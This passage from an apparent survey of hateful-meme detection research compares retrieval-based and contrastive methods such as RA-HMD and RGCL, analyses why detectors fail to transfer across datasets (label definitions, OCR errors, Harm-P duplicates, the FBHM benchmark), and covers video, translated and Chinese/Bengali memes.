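| Hateful Memes | 50.0 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 82.1 |
| HarMeme | 65.0 | 55.2 | 81.7 | 76.8 | 88.1 |
| MAMI | 50.0 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 68.4 | 79.9 |
| Harm-P | 51.3 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
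| MultiOFF | 61.1 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 71.1 |
| PrideMM | 51.3 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 78.1 |

With labeled memes from the new dataset in its database, RA-HMD averages 70.7%. That is 10 points more than the fine-tuned model without them and 11 points less than RA-HMD trained on the new dataset. The gap from the trained version is within about six points on HarMeme and MAMI but 27 points on Harm-P. Database size doesn't explain the larger gap on Harm-P, because HarMeme and Harm-P each supply about 3,000 memes.

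The CLIP column gives results for a much smaller model trained on the same labels. This model clearly beats RA-HMD's database on Hateful Memes, Harm-P and PrideMM, and clearly loses on HarMeme and MAMI. The gap on MultiOFF is two memes. RGCL, which also uses CLIP, beats the database on all six datasets when trained on the labels.

Mei and colleagues call this a "low-resource" setting because the system isn't allowed to update its weights. The term can mislead, because the database still holds the new dataset's whole training set, from 445 memes for MultiOFF to 9,000 for MAMI. They varied how many neighbours vote, but not how many labelled memes the database contains. It therefore isn't clear how well RA-HMD would work when a platform has only the first 50 examples of a new kind of hateful meme, which is when it would most want to avoid retraining.

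Comparisons with other systems are also uneven because the systems used different amounts of labelled data. With a general prompt and no labelled memes, GPT-4o averaged 64.7% on the six datasets, six points below RA-HMD. LOREHM, a prompting system built on a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, used a few labelled examples. RA-HMD leads it by 3.7 points on Hateful Memes and 8.0 on HarMeme, but by only 0.2 on MAMI.

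### How much the labels contribute

RA-HMD can classify a meme with its linear head, with a neighbour vote, or by answering in words. All three use the same trained model, which makes it possible to see what the new labels do. Mei and colleagues report these AUROCs for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Way of classifying | Hateful Memes, trained on it | Hateful Memes, trained on HarMeme | HarMeme, trained on it | HarMeme, trained on Hateful Memes |
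|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 91.1 | 59.5 | 93.2 | 57.9 |
| Answer in words | 90.2 | 74.2 | 92.8 | 64.5 |
| Neighbour vote, with labelled memes from the test dataset's training set | 90.8 | 77.1 | 93.2 | 88.8 |

On the training dataset, all three perform almost equally well. After transfer, the linear head is only slightly better than guessing, while the vote scores 17.6 points higher on Hateful Memes and 30.9 points higher on HarMeme. The model's weights are identical in each comparison, so the difference must come from the new labels and the switch to voting. Voting by itself probably contributes little to AUROC, since when Mei and colleagues used a vote with the old database for RGCL, it scored only 0.6 points more than the linear head.

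The head fails because it scores memes along a direction that separates the classes in one dataset but not in the other. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain the failure, since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, imagine an embedding with two numbers, where the head has learned to use only the first. In the new dataset, harmful memes lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and harmless ones at (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first number is unrelated to the label, so the head's AUROC is 50. But a harmful meme has a similarity of 1 to the labelled memes at its own point and at most −0.28 to any harmless one, so a vote among its nearest neighbours will always be correct.

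So the embedding can contain useful information about the new memes even when the head can't use it. A new linear head, trained on the new labels with the embedding frozen, might also recover that information. Mei and colleagues don't report that experiment, which would show whether the vote has any advantage over other ways of using the same labels.

Comparing the vote with the linear head also overstates the value of the labels. On Hateful Memes, the same model scores 74.2 without new labels when it answers in words, only 2.9 points below the vote. On HarMeme, where answering in words works poorly, the gap is 24.3 points.

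The most informative test is in an appendix, where Mei and colleagues apply the neighbour vote to Qwen2-VL-7B before any training on memes and after ordinary fine-tuning. The table combines those results with the scores for answers in words:

| Model | Hateful Memes, no new labels (answer in words) | Hateful Memes, new labels (vote) | HarMeme, no new labels (answer in words) | HarMeme, new labels (vote) |
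|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on memes | 71.9 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the other dataset | 71.1 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 84.5 |
| RA-HMD on the other dataset | 74.2 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 88.8 |

A model never trained on hate labels gets an AUROC of 80.1 on HarMeme by looking up similar labelled memes. RA-HMD's training raises this to 88.8. Most of the improvement from 64.8 to 88.8 therefore comes from the labels, and the training adds the other 8.7 points. Without new labels, the same training does not improve AUROC on HarMeme.

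On Hateful Memes, the total improvement is only 5.2 points, from 71.9 to 77.1, and the labels and the training contribute about equally. Labelled neighbours are probably less useful there because of the benign confounders. HarMeme was not built with such confounders. Its annotators also counted much mild mockery of public figures as harmful, so the people and topics in a meme may already predict its label fairly well.

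These figures don't isolate the effect of RA-HMD's contrastive loss, because RA-HMD also changes the language model and adds a small network whose output is used for the vote. The two control models don have this network, so their votes use the last hidden state directly. Cosine similarity between hidden states may be a poor measure of how alike two memes are, even when the states contain the right information. RA-HMD's advantage over the controls may therefore be larger than better training alone would produce.

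Labelled examples can also go into the prompt, but this works less well than the vote. With four examples in the prompt, RA-HMD reached an AUROC of 74.3 on Hateful Memes and 73.2 on HarMeme, compared with 77.1 and 88.8 for the vote. The vote had an advantage because it used the 20 closest memes, but Mei and colleagues found that adding more examples to the prompt didn't reliably help.

### What the contrastive loss adds to transfer

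To find out which part of RA-HMD's training matters for transfer, Mei and colleagues removed one part at a time. Stage 1 adapts the language model, and stage 2 adds the contrastive loss. Every version in the table trains on one dataset and then votes with labelled memes from the other:

| Training | Hateful Memes, AUROC | Hateful Memes, accuracy | HarMeme, AUROC | HarMeme, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
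| Both stages | 77.1 | 69.3 | 88.8 | 81.7 |
| Stage 1 only | 74.4 | 66.7 | 86.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage 2 only | 72.0 | 62.1 | 84.9 | 78.1 |
| All losses in a single stage | 72.2 | 65.3 | 87.5 | 80.2 |
| Both stages, no contrastive loss | 73.8 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 76.5 |
| Both stages, no cross-entropy in stage 2 | 76.4 | 67.9 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Both stages, no word loss in stage 1 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 81.1 |

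When the model is tested on a dataset it was not trained on, adding the contrastive stage to stage 1 raises AUROC by 2.7 points on Hateful Memes and 2.5 on HarMeme. When it trains and tests on the same dataset, the gains are only 0.9 and 1.2. This supports the claim by Mei and colleagues that contrastive training matters more for unfamiliar memes. Cross-dataset accuracy also rises by 2.6 and 3.0 points, or 26 and 11 memes. Neither gain is large, but both AUROC and accuracy improve on both datasets.

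Removing only the contrastive loss from stage 2 has a bigger effect. AUROC falls by 3.3 points on Hateful Memes and 5.9 on HarMeme, and accuracy falls by about five points on both. Part of this drop must come from the remaining cross-entropy training making the representation space less useful for the other dataset, because the model trained without the contrastive loss does worse than one that stops after stage 1. Stage 2 with the contrastive loss scores about 2.5 to 3 points higher than stopping after stage 1.

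Cross-entropy still has some benefit, since removing it from stage 2 while keeping the contrastive loss lowers all four scores by one or two points. The two losses seem to work better together, perhaps because cross-entropy separates the classes while the contrastive loss groups similar memes.

Stage 2 alone does worse than the untrained model's hidden states on Hateful Memes, with an AUROC of 72.0 against 74.5, but better on HarMeme, with 84.9 against 80.1. Contrastive training on one hate dataset can therefore improve or worsen the representation space for memes from another. The direction of transfer could matter because Hateful Memes has 8,500 training examples, nearly three times as many as HarMeme.

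RA-HMD's transfer also doesn't depend entirely on Qwen2-VL-7B. With new labels in the database, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 62.8% on Hateful Memes and 78.4% on HarMeme, and LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 65.2% and 81.9%. Since LLaVA shares RGCL's image encoder, good transfer to HarMeme doesn't require a newer one. But the controls that separate the effect of training from that of the labels cover only Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes and HarMeme, so we don't know how well a vote would work with an untrained model on MAMI, Harm-P, MultiOFF or PrideMM.

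### Retrieval without labels

Similar memes might help even without their labels, for example by showing how people usually use a template. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SyRHM*, tested a system that uses them this way. First, a vision-language model lists the people, objects and words in each meme and describes what it means. The system embeds the picture, list and description with CLIP and finds the three most similar memes in an unlabelled collection. It then passes their lists and descriptions, without the pictures, to a language model that translates the evidence into logical statements and plans the steps of an argument. Finally, the vision-language model looks at the original meme and follows the plan to reach a decision.

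SyRHM doesn't train on memes at all. The table compares its accuracy with that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model inside it, when that model works alone:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | SyRHM |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| HarMeme | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Harm-P | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| MultiOFF | 64.4 | 69.8 |

To test what they call cross-dataset generalisation, Wang and colleagues kept HarMeme as the test set and changed the dataset from which they retrieved memes. Accuracy was 68.9% without retrieval, 68.9% with memes from Hateful Memes, 70.3% with those from either HarMeme or Harm-P, and 75.1% with those from MultiOFF. Retrieving from Hateful Memes therefore did not improve accuracy, and retrieving from HarMeme itself gave five more correct answers out of 354.

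The result with MultiOFF is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that MultiOFF and Harm-P share more political and COVID-related content with HarMeme. But MultiOFF is about the 2016 election, years before the pandemic, and Harm-P's memes about American politics did no better than HarMeme's own. MultiOFF's lead over HarMeme's own memes is 17 test memes, and changing only the search's weights for pictures, lists and descriptions moved SyRHM's accuracy between 65.0% and 71.8%. The lead needs to be replicated on another test set before anyone relies on it.

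This experiment with SyRHM suggests that similar memes are of limited use without their labels. On the same HarMeme test set, the accuracy of the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B rose 8.3 points when a vote among labelled neighbours replaced its written answers. The two systems use different models and searches, so the comparison is only approximate. The SyRHM experiment doesn't test labelled neighbours, and it can't test whether a learned space transfers because SyRHM doesn't have one.

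## Why detectors fail on a new dataset

A detector trained on one collection of memes is usually poor at recognising hate in another. Researchers have proposed four main reasons. The datasets may define hate or harm differently, the detector may have learned cues that work in only one of them, it may carry over only what it learned from text, or flawed benchmarks may have overstated how well it worked in the first place.

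### Labels that mean different things

One meme in HarMeme's COVID-19 collection refers to drinking a bottle of disinfectant. It attacks no group, so it isn't hateful by Facebook's definition, but HarMeme labels it harmful. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) suggests that the hint at self-harm was enough for that label. A detector that had learned Facebook's definition perfectly would still misclassify this meme on HarMeme.

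In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) show how much two reasonable label schemes can differ on the same memes. They relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (prejudice, calls for segregation and stereotypes that disqualify a group).

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

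A perfect detector of incivility would mislabel 19% of these memes if the labels marked intolerance instead. A change of definition alone can therefore produce an error rate about as high as RGCL's 21% on Hateful Memes. The original "hateful" label captured most intolerance towards identity groups but largely missed political intolerance and rudeness.

Annotators also apply the same labeling scheme differently. The two expert annotators agreed with each other on about 90% of the memes, but each agreed with a trained non-expert on only about 70%.

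Changing the criteria in the prompt can change a model's accuracy without any training, as GPT-4o's results on PrideMM showed. Pan, Quan and colleagues built a system around this idea in *Read as You See* (2025). A small multimodal model describes the meme, including the race and gender of the people in it. A language model then applies written guidelines, which the researchers drew up from each dataset's definitions and annotation rules. On MAMI, this system did about as well as RA-HMD, which was trained on 9,000 labelled memes.

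Differences in definition can't explain every failure, though. PrideMM and Hateful Memes both label memes as hateful or not, yet the detectors that Sharma and Patil trained on PrideMM did poorly on Hateful Memes. The two sets of annotation guidelines differ, but surely by less than hate differs from mild mockery of politicians.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* also reports results for five systems trained on HarMeme and Harm-P combined. All five did slightly worse on HarMeme than with separate training, by 1.4 to 2.1 points of AUROC, and four did worse on Harm-P, even though the two datasets share a definition of harm. The drops are small, but they suggest that the features that predict harm in pandemic memes are of little use for political ones.

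### Memes that look different

Every meme in Hateful Memes has clean, exactly transcribed text in the same white font over a stock photo, but real memes are messier. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest and estimated that 15% were plain text and 7% were screenshots, types that Hateful Memes doesn't contain. They also point out that the winner of Facebook's competition exploited a simple statistical bias introduced when the dataset was made.

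To see how much these differences matter, they took classifiers trained on Hateful Memes and tested them on 540 memes from each source. They also replaced the exact captions in Hateful Memes with the output of optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from pictures. The table gives F1 for the hateful class:

| Classifier | Hateful Memes, exact text | Hateful Memes, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
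|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text, late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Image and text, MMBT | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text only, BERT | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| CLIP image encoder, linear head | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The late-fusion classifier lost about 3 points to bad transcription and another 9 to the change of source. BERT lost 9 points to bad transcription and no more from the change to Pinterest. Some of the apparent failure to generalise therefore comes from transcription errors.

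Later OCR tools haven't solved this. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on HarMeme and Harm-P in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, and the best made about one error for every two words. When they withheld all the text, MOMENTA's F1 on HarMeme fell from 80.8 to 38.1.

CLIP's score held up on Pinterest memes, but this is weak evidence for Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that it generalises very well. Its F1 was 0.569, while a classifier that flags every meme would score 0.54, since 37% of them are hateful. The Pinterest labels are also rough because they come from search terms such as "sexist" and "wholesome". In a manual check of 100 memes, 80% of the "hateful" labels and 94% of the others were right.

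In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) found a much larger gap with UNITER. After training on Hateful Memes, UNITER had an AUROC of 56 on 1,751 memes from 4chan and caught only 24% of the hateful ones. After training on 4chan memes, it had an AUROC of 99 on 400 other memes from the same board. Their definition of hate is close to Facebook's, so differences in labeling probably explain little of the gap.

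But 99 is suspiciously high for this task. Popular memes circulate in many near-identical versions, and the description of the data mentions no check for versions of the same meme in both the training and test sets. The 56 is more trustworthy, and it is a poor score.

### FBHM: the same meme with ten targets

In ordinary datasets, a meme's target and its method of attack tend to go together. If a detector misses attacks on one group, the cause could be either the group or the method. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the two.

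The dataset's creators defined 25 rhetorical devices. Some hide the attack, for example by replacing words for skin colour with computer colour codes, or by declaring "opposite day" after a tolerant sentence. Others are deliberately harmless, such as counterspeech that repeats hateful vocabulary to reject it. Four researchers selected 500 base memes from about 800 candidate templates and made ten versions of each, changing only the target. The targets are Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. Two experts independently labelled the base memes, with a kappa of 0.84.

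Of the resulting 5,000 memes, 67% are hateful. The researchers set aside 500 memes, made from 50 base memes, for adapting models and used the other 4,500 for testing. The table shows macro-F1 for Qwen-3, an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model. The last column gives its score after "steering", a method that uses the 500 memes.

| Qwen-3 version | Hateful Memes | MAMI | FBHM | FBHM after steering |
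|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on memes | 68.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 74.1 | 45.5 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuned on MAMI | 70.2 | 80.2 | 46.8 | 75.4 |

Random guessing would score about 49 on FBHM, and answering "hateful" every time would score 40. Two other open models, Pixtral and InternVL-3.5, scored between 41 and 47. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 50.2 and GPT-4.1-mini 52.4. The guideline-based system from Pan and colleagues scored 48.4.

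The accuracy and macro-F1 of the version fine-tuned on Hateful Memes imply that it flagged about 72% of FBHM's hateful memes and 80% of its harmless ones, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart. Most likely it flagged memes with hostile words next to the name of a group, which FBHM's harmless memes contain by design.

Qwen-3 did just as badly on FBHM before it was fine-tuned on Hateful Memes or MAMI, so the fine-tuning taught it nothing that helped with FBHM. The scores therefore don't prove Bhaskar and colleagues' claim that the models learned shortcuts peculiar to their training datasets. FBHM is also a collection of hard cases, so its scores aren't estimates of performance on everyday memes.

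The steering method leaves all the model's weights frozen. It adds a learned vector $v_l$ to the hidden state $h_l$ at every layer *l*:

$$h'_l=h_l+c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is a learned weight for each layer, and *c* sets the overall strength. Training adjusts about 131,000 parameters so that the model gives the right label and imitates the answers it would give with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Afterwards, the version fine-tuned on Hateful Memes flagged about 86% of the hateful memes and 38% of the harmless ones.

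Only Qwen-3 recovered to between 72 and 75. With the same method, Pixtral reached 58 to 72 and InternVL-3.5 only 52 to 57.

A model can hardly learn 25 new kinds of reasoning from fifty base memes, so Qwen-3's hidden states must already have contained much of the relevant information. But the 500 examples use the same devices as the test set, and the device often predicts the label, since five of the 25 are always harmless and most of the others are mainly hateful. A steered model could therefore do well by recognising the harmless devices, which would be another cue that works in only one dataset. Leaving some devices out of the 500 examples and testing on the omitted ones would show whether it does this.

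Low-rank adaptation with the same 500 memes left Qwen-3 at about 46 to 47. All three adapted versions scored nearly the same as the untouched model on every test set, whatever they had been fine-tuned on before, so the adapters may have learned almost nothing. The result therefore doesn't establish that changing weights needs more data.

FBHM has only been used on models that generate text, so its implications for CLIP-based detectors are a matter of inference. They would probably do no better without adaptation. Counterspeech shares its topic and vocabulary with the hate it rejects, and CLIP tends to place such memes close together. Steering wouldn't transfer directly either. Adding one constant vector to the final embedding changes a linear head's score to

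$$w\cdot(g+v)+b=(w\cdot g+b)+w\cdot v$$

This raises or lowers every meme's score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves AUROC unchanged. Steering can do more inside a language model because later layers process the changed states. A CLIP-based detector would need steering vectors inside CLIP's layers. Another option is to use the 500 memes to retrain the detector's small network or fill its retrieval database.

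### Does only the text carry over?

*Text or Image?* argues that detectors can apply what they learn from a meme's text to new datasets, but that what they learn from its picture is tied to the training dataset. The researchers used three models: VisualBERT, UNITER, and a combination of RoBERTa for text and ResNet for images. They fine-tuned each model separately on HarMeme, MAMI and Hateful Memes, then tested each resulting detector on all three datasets. Macro-F1 averaged 0.76 on the training dataset and 0.47 on the others.

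They then trained BERT on 107,000 text posts from nine hate speech datasets, without any memes. Given only the text of the memes, it scored 0.48 on HarMeme, 0.53 on MAMI and 0.52 on Hateful Memes. UNITER's best transfer scores were 0.57, 0.54 and 0.53. These similar scores are weak evidence that UNITER relied on text, because a coin flip would score about 0.5 and two systems that barely work can get similar scores for unrelated reasons.

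To measure the contribution of text directly, they used Shapley values. The method hides different combinations of words and image patches and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Write φ(*T*) for the total over the words and φ(*I*) for the total over the patches. The contribution of text is then

$$\frac{\phi(T)}{\phi(T)+\phi(I)}$$

The text's share of the credit averaged 83%, and fell to 52% when machine-written image descriptions were added to the training text. Both figures come only from the RoBERTa and ResNet combination. The formula as printed also lets positive and negative contributions cancel. If the words contribute +0.4 and two image patches contribute +0.5 and −0.4, the text gets 80% of the credit even though the patches had more influence. The paper cites a 2022 study of COVID-19 memes that used another method and found the image twice as important as the text.

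The best evidence comes from 100 hateful memes of well-known people, which researchers made harmless by changing either the person or the text. After training on Hateful Memes, the RoBERTa and ResNet model scored 0.75 on the memes with new text but only 0.43 on those with a new person, often failing to detect that the picture had changed. However, one of the swaps was between Hitler and Anne Frank, and a ResNet trained to recognise everyday objects has little chance of identifying them.

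CLIP is a very different image encoder. It learned from captions that often name famous people, and it can read some of the words in a picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* compared small classifiers trained on each of its encoders alone:

| Dataset | Text encoder, AUROC | Image encoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| HarMeme (Harm-C) | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| Harm-P, without duplicates | 67.9 | 68.5 |

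The paper attributes the image encoder's better performance to its ability to recognize text in images, which is plausible because the caption is part of the picture. CLIP's text encoder also seems to handle meme text poorly. By comparison, the text-only BERT baseline from Kiela's team scored 69.0 on Hateful Memes, though on a slightly different test set.

These results contradict *Text or Image?* less directly than they seem to, because the words could carry most of the useful information even when they reach the network through the image encoder. *Text or Image?* also trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so its comparison doesn't measure transfer. A better test would erase the words from the pictures, as HateSieve does before generating new memes, and then measure how well CLIP's image encoder transfers with and without the words.

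Some evidence that images matter is hard to interpret. Jennifer and colleagues trained a detector on hateful 4chan images without text and harmless Facebook memes with text, so either the source of an image or the presence of text predicted every training label. The detector reached an AUROC of 81, which they take to mean that pictures convey hate without words, but it may have learned those differences instead of hate.

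Larger multimodal models seem to use both the text and the image in a meme. Bhaskar and colleagues examined 50 hateful memes that their best steered version of Qwen-3 had missed. In 27 of them, hiding either the text or part of the image corrected the answer. For CLIP-based detectors, it remains unclear which part carries over to a new dataset.

### Duplicates in Harm-P

Inflated scores on the training dataset can make a failure to transfer look worse than it is. The clearest case is Harm-P, whose original version had copies of training memes in its validation and test sets, according to Breiteneder and colleagues. The dataset's creators later released a corrected version.

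*Unpacking Hateful Memes* removed the duplicates itself. The training set shrank from 3,020 memes to 1,237 and the test set from 355 to 319. Accuracy fell dramatically:

| System | Original Harm-P | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper | 87.6 | 63.9 |
| ExplainHM | 90.7 | 59.0 |

The smaller training set probably explains only a little of this, since the removed memes were copies. Model selection also matters. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* says that ExplainHM's original results came from the version of the model with the best test score, while the new results came from a version chosen on validation memes. On HarMeme, where the selection method also changed but the paper reports no duplicates, ExplainHM's accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Most of its 32-point drop on Harm-P must therefore have another cause, most obviously the duplicates. Breiteneder and colleagues independently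 got F1 scores of about 60 to 68 on the corrected Harm-P.

RGCL's 89.9% and RA-HMD's 91.6% on Harm-P are as high as other systems' scores on the original version of the dataset, so Mei and colleagues almost certainly used that version. Neither score reliably measures how well either system recognises new political memes. RGCL still beats Hate-CLIPper on all five other datasets.

The duplicates also help to explain why RA-HMD's neighbour vote scored 27 points below the trained version on Harm-P. A trained model can memorise a meme that reappears in the test set, while one or two copies carry little weight in a vote among 20 neighbours. The vote's accuracy of 64.5% is close to what other systems achieve without duplicates, so the true loss in accuracy from transfer may be much smaller than 27 points.

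Duplicates also interfere with RGCL's training, because the pseudo-gold positive for a duplicated meme is its own copy. The meme and its copy already have a similarity of 1, so the network learns nothing from pulling them together.

However, benchmark errors can't explain the low transfer scores themselves. An AUROC of 62.9 on Hateful Memes is poor no matter how well MemePIVOT really performs on PrideMM.

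### What a contrastive loss could fix

A contrastive loss can't correct for a change of definition, because it uses whatever labels it is given. With HarMeme's labels, it pulls the disinfectant meme towards memes that attack people. New labels in a retrieval database can supply the new definition, but only if the embedding still distinguishes the two kinds of meme, which class collapse would prevent.

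RGCL has a better chance against misleading cues if the training set contains exceptions to them. Suppose a group's name appears in 90 of 100 hateful memes and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The ten harmless memes with the name are likely to lie close to the hateful ones, so RGCL would select them as hard negatives and push them away. If the name appeared in every hateful meme and no harmless one, it would perfectly separate the two classes, and the loss would reward the network for relying on it. Mei and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, so RGCL could not learn that a cue fails on other datasets.

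Researchers can also create the exceptions. *Labels or Input?* (Singh, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) took memes from Hateful Memes that paired hateful text with a non-hateful picture and generated 2,479 harmless counterparts. One model described the picture, another identified which part was hateful, GPT-4o-mini wrote a neutral caption for the same scene, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the new meme. In principle, a detector trained on similar pictures with both labels should stop treating the picture's subject as a sign of hate.

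Adding these memes to the training set raised the weighted F1 of a CLIP classifier from 47.7 to 51.8, and F1 also rose for five of the six other models. But CLIP's accuracy rose only from 58.3% to 58.6%, and about 59% of the test memes are harmless, so answering "not hateful" every time would be just as accurate. The researchers also discarded some training memes to balance the classes. If they balanced only the larger training set, that alone could have made CLIP flag more memes and raised its F1. They tested only on Hateful Memes, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactual memes help detectors work on a new dataset.

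Singh and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy training, which treats each generated meme as a separate example. A contrastive loss could instead use each generated meme as a hard negative for its original, much as HateSieve does with its generated counterparts. The ten versions of a hateful meme in FBHM could also serve as positives for one another, which would train the network to ignore which group the meme attacks. Harmless counterspeech about the same groups would supply the negatives.

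Training on pairs with the same text and different pictures could likewise make a detector rely more on the image, as long as CLIP encodes the difference. One could test whether what a detector learns from pictures transfers at all by training RGCL on Hateful Memes with and without its image confounders and comparing the two versions on another dataset.

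## Videos, other languages and other kinds of harm

Nearly all the evidence on RGCL and RA-HMD comes from English memes. Researchers have since worked on videos, other languages and other harms, but few have tested the same method. The video detector described below has a contrastive loss that ignores hate labels, and the studies of other languages have no contrastive loss. The work on other harms retrains CLIP contrastively, but for a different purpose.

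### Hateful videos

A single embedding of a whole video may miss one hateful sentence among minutes of harmless talk. *CLARA* therefore cuts each video into clips that follow the speaker's sentences, using timestamps from the speech recogniser Whisper. A typical clip lasts just over two seconds. Whisper also encodes the sound of each clip, a vision transformer encodes its frames, and BERT encodes the transcript and any words on the screen. To merge the results, CLARA picks three of its eight small networks for each clip.

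For its contrastive loss, CLARA draws two runs of clips from each video, one covering 20% of the clips and the other 80%, and averages the embeddings in each. The two averages form the positive pair, and runs from the other videos in the batch are the negatives. Like the similar loss on altered copies, this one pushes apart examples of the same class, which is a weakness when there are only two classes. In HateMM, one of the test collections, 40% of the videos are hateful, so in a batch of 32 the loss pushes a hateful video away from about 12 other hateful ones.

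CLARA also uses written rationales, but not in the contrastive loss. Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model, receives 20 frames, the title and the transcript. It first describes the video neutrally, then classifies it as hateful or not and gives reasons. BERT encodes this text, and a transformer processes it together with the clips. Because the text includes Qwen3-VL's classification, CLARA's inputs include another model's answer.

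The table gives accuracy. The scores for always giving the most common answer follow from the class counts. MultiHateClip's positive class includes both hateful and offensive videos.

| Dataset | Most common answer | Qwen3-VL alone | Best other system | CLARA without contrastive loss | CLARA without rationales | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 59.9 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
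| MultiHateClip, Chinese | 67.1 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| MultiHateClip, English | 67.2 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 72.7 | 76.3 |
| DeHate | 68.3 | 65.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.5 |

CLARA leads on all four datasets. The contrastive loss adds 5.8 points on HateMM but only 1.4 to 2.2 on the other three. The full system's accuracy varies by 0.9 to 3.5 points between test folds, so the smaller gains are convincing mainly because the loss helps on every dataset. The rationales matter more than the loss on all four. Their quality matters too, since accuracy on the Chinese videos was 70.8% both with rationales from the older LLaVA-1.5 and with no rationales.

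Among the competing systems, MoRE is the most similar to RGCL because it retrieves hateful and non-hateful neighbours for each video. It reached 81.3% on HateMM, but on the other three datasets it beat always giving the most common answer by only two or three points.

*CLARA* doesn't test transfer between video datasets, since each model was trained and tested on the same dataset. HateMM and DeHate both include videos from the platform BitChute, so training on one and testing on the other would be an easy first test. CLARA's results are evidence that a contrastive loss can help with video, but not evidence about hate-aware training or about CLIP, which CLARA doesn't use.

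### Translating memes

A platform that works in many languages may translate posts into English before checking them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested how translation affects meme detection. They took existing meme collections in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish and used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages. They left the pictures unchanged, including any words in them, and had seven general vision-language models classify the memes.

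Wang and colleagues report that translation lowered F1 for every model, though they show the scores only as heatmaps. Translation can change a meme's apparent meaning. In one Arabic example, someone arguing with their partner makes an exaggerated complaint, something like "you've put me off dating". The literal English version, "You made me hate girls", looks like an attack on women.

Bad translation may be only part of the explanation. Native speakers rated samples of the translations and gave full marks for meaning to English captions translated into German or Arabic. If F1 really fell for those too, something else must have contributed, perhaps a mismatch between the translated caption and the untranslated words in the picture. A CLIP-based detector would face the same mismatch, since CLIP's image encoder also picks up some of those words.

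The paper also recommends writing the prompt in the meme's own language, but its tables don't support this as a general rule. Without examples in the prompt, switching from English to the native language lowered average F1 for five of the seven models. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.1 to 55.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose slightly, from 66.3 to 67.1, but that gain depends on one German meme. Gemini's German error rates and F1 scores exactly fit a test set of 19 memes, 11 hateful and 8 harmless. With the German prompt, Gemini classified one more meme correctly, which raised its German F1 from 63.5 to 70.8.

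Adding examples helped more reliably. With native-language prompts, one example per label raised the average F1 of all seven models, and GPT-4o mini's recovered to 65.6. Native speakers chose the examples, and the researchers tried only one set per language, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The improvement is consistent with the finding that labelled neighbours from a new dataset help RA-HMD.

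In the study's one real transfer test, the researchers fine-tuned two specialised detectors, PromptHate and Pro-Cap, on one language at a time and tested them on the rest. PromptHate did well on Italian memes after training on Spanish ones, but its performance collapsed between distant languages. The collections also differ in subject and in what was labelled as hate, so language may not be the only cause. Neither detector uses a contrastive loss on CLIP embeddings. PromptHate gives a language model a structured text prompt, and Pro-Cap turns the picture into captions for a text classifier. The study is therefore about the general problem of moderating memes across languages.

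### Background knowledge for Chinese and Bengali memes

The Chinese phrase *sha diao* literally means "sand sculpture", but it is also internet slang that can be a vulgar insult or a joke at one's own expense. One meme combines it with a pointing finger, which makes it an insult. A detector that hasn't learned the slang has no basis for classifying the meme as an attack.

*KID* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies such knowledge as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each meme and inserts a short explanation after important people, brands or symbols. Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives the meme with this description and learns to produce the label both in words and through a classification head. This training resembles the first stage of RA-HMD, but KID has no contrastive stage.

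| System | Chinese, F1 | Bengali, F1 | Bengali, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear head | 79.5 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both outputs | 81.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| The same with a plain description | 81.6 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a few examples | 73.6 | 80.4 | 85.4 |
| KID | 84.5 | 89.9 | 90.3 |

CLIP does surprisingly well. Its F1 is within 2.4 points of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on Chinese memes and level with it on Bengali ones.

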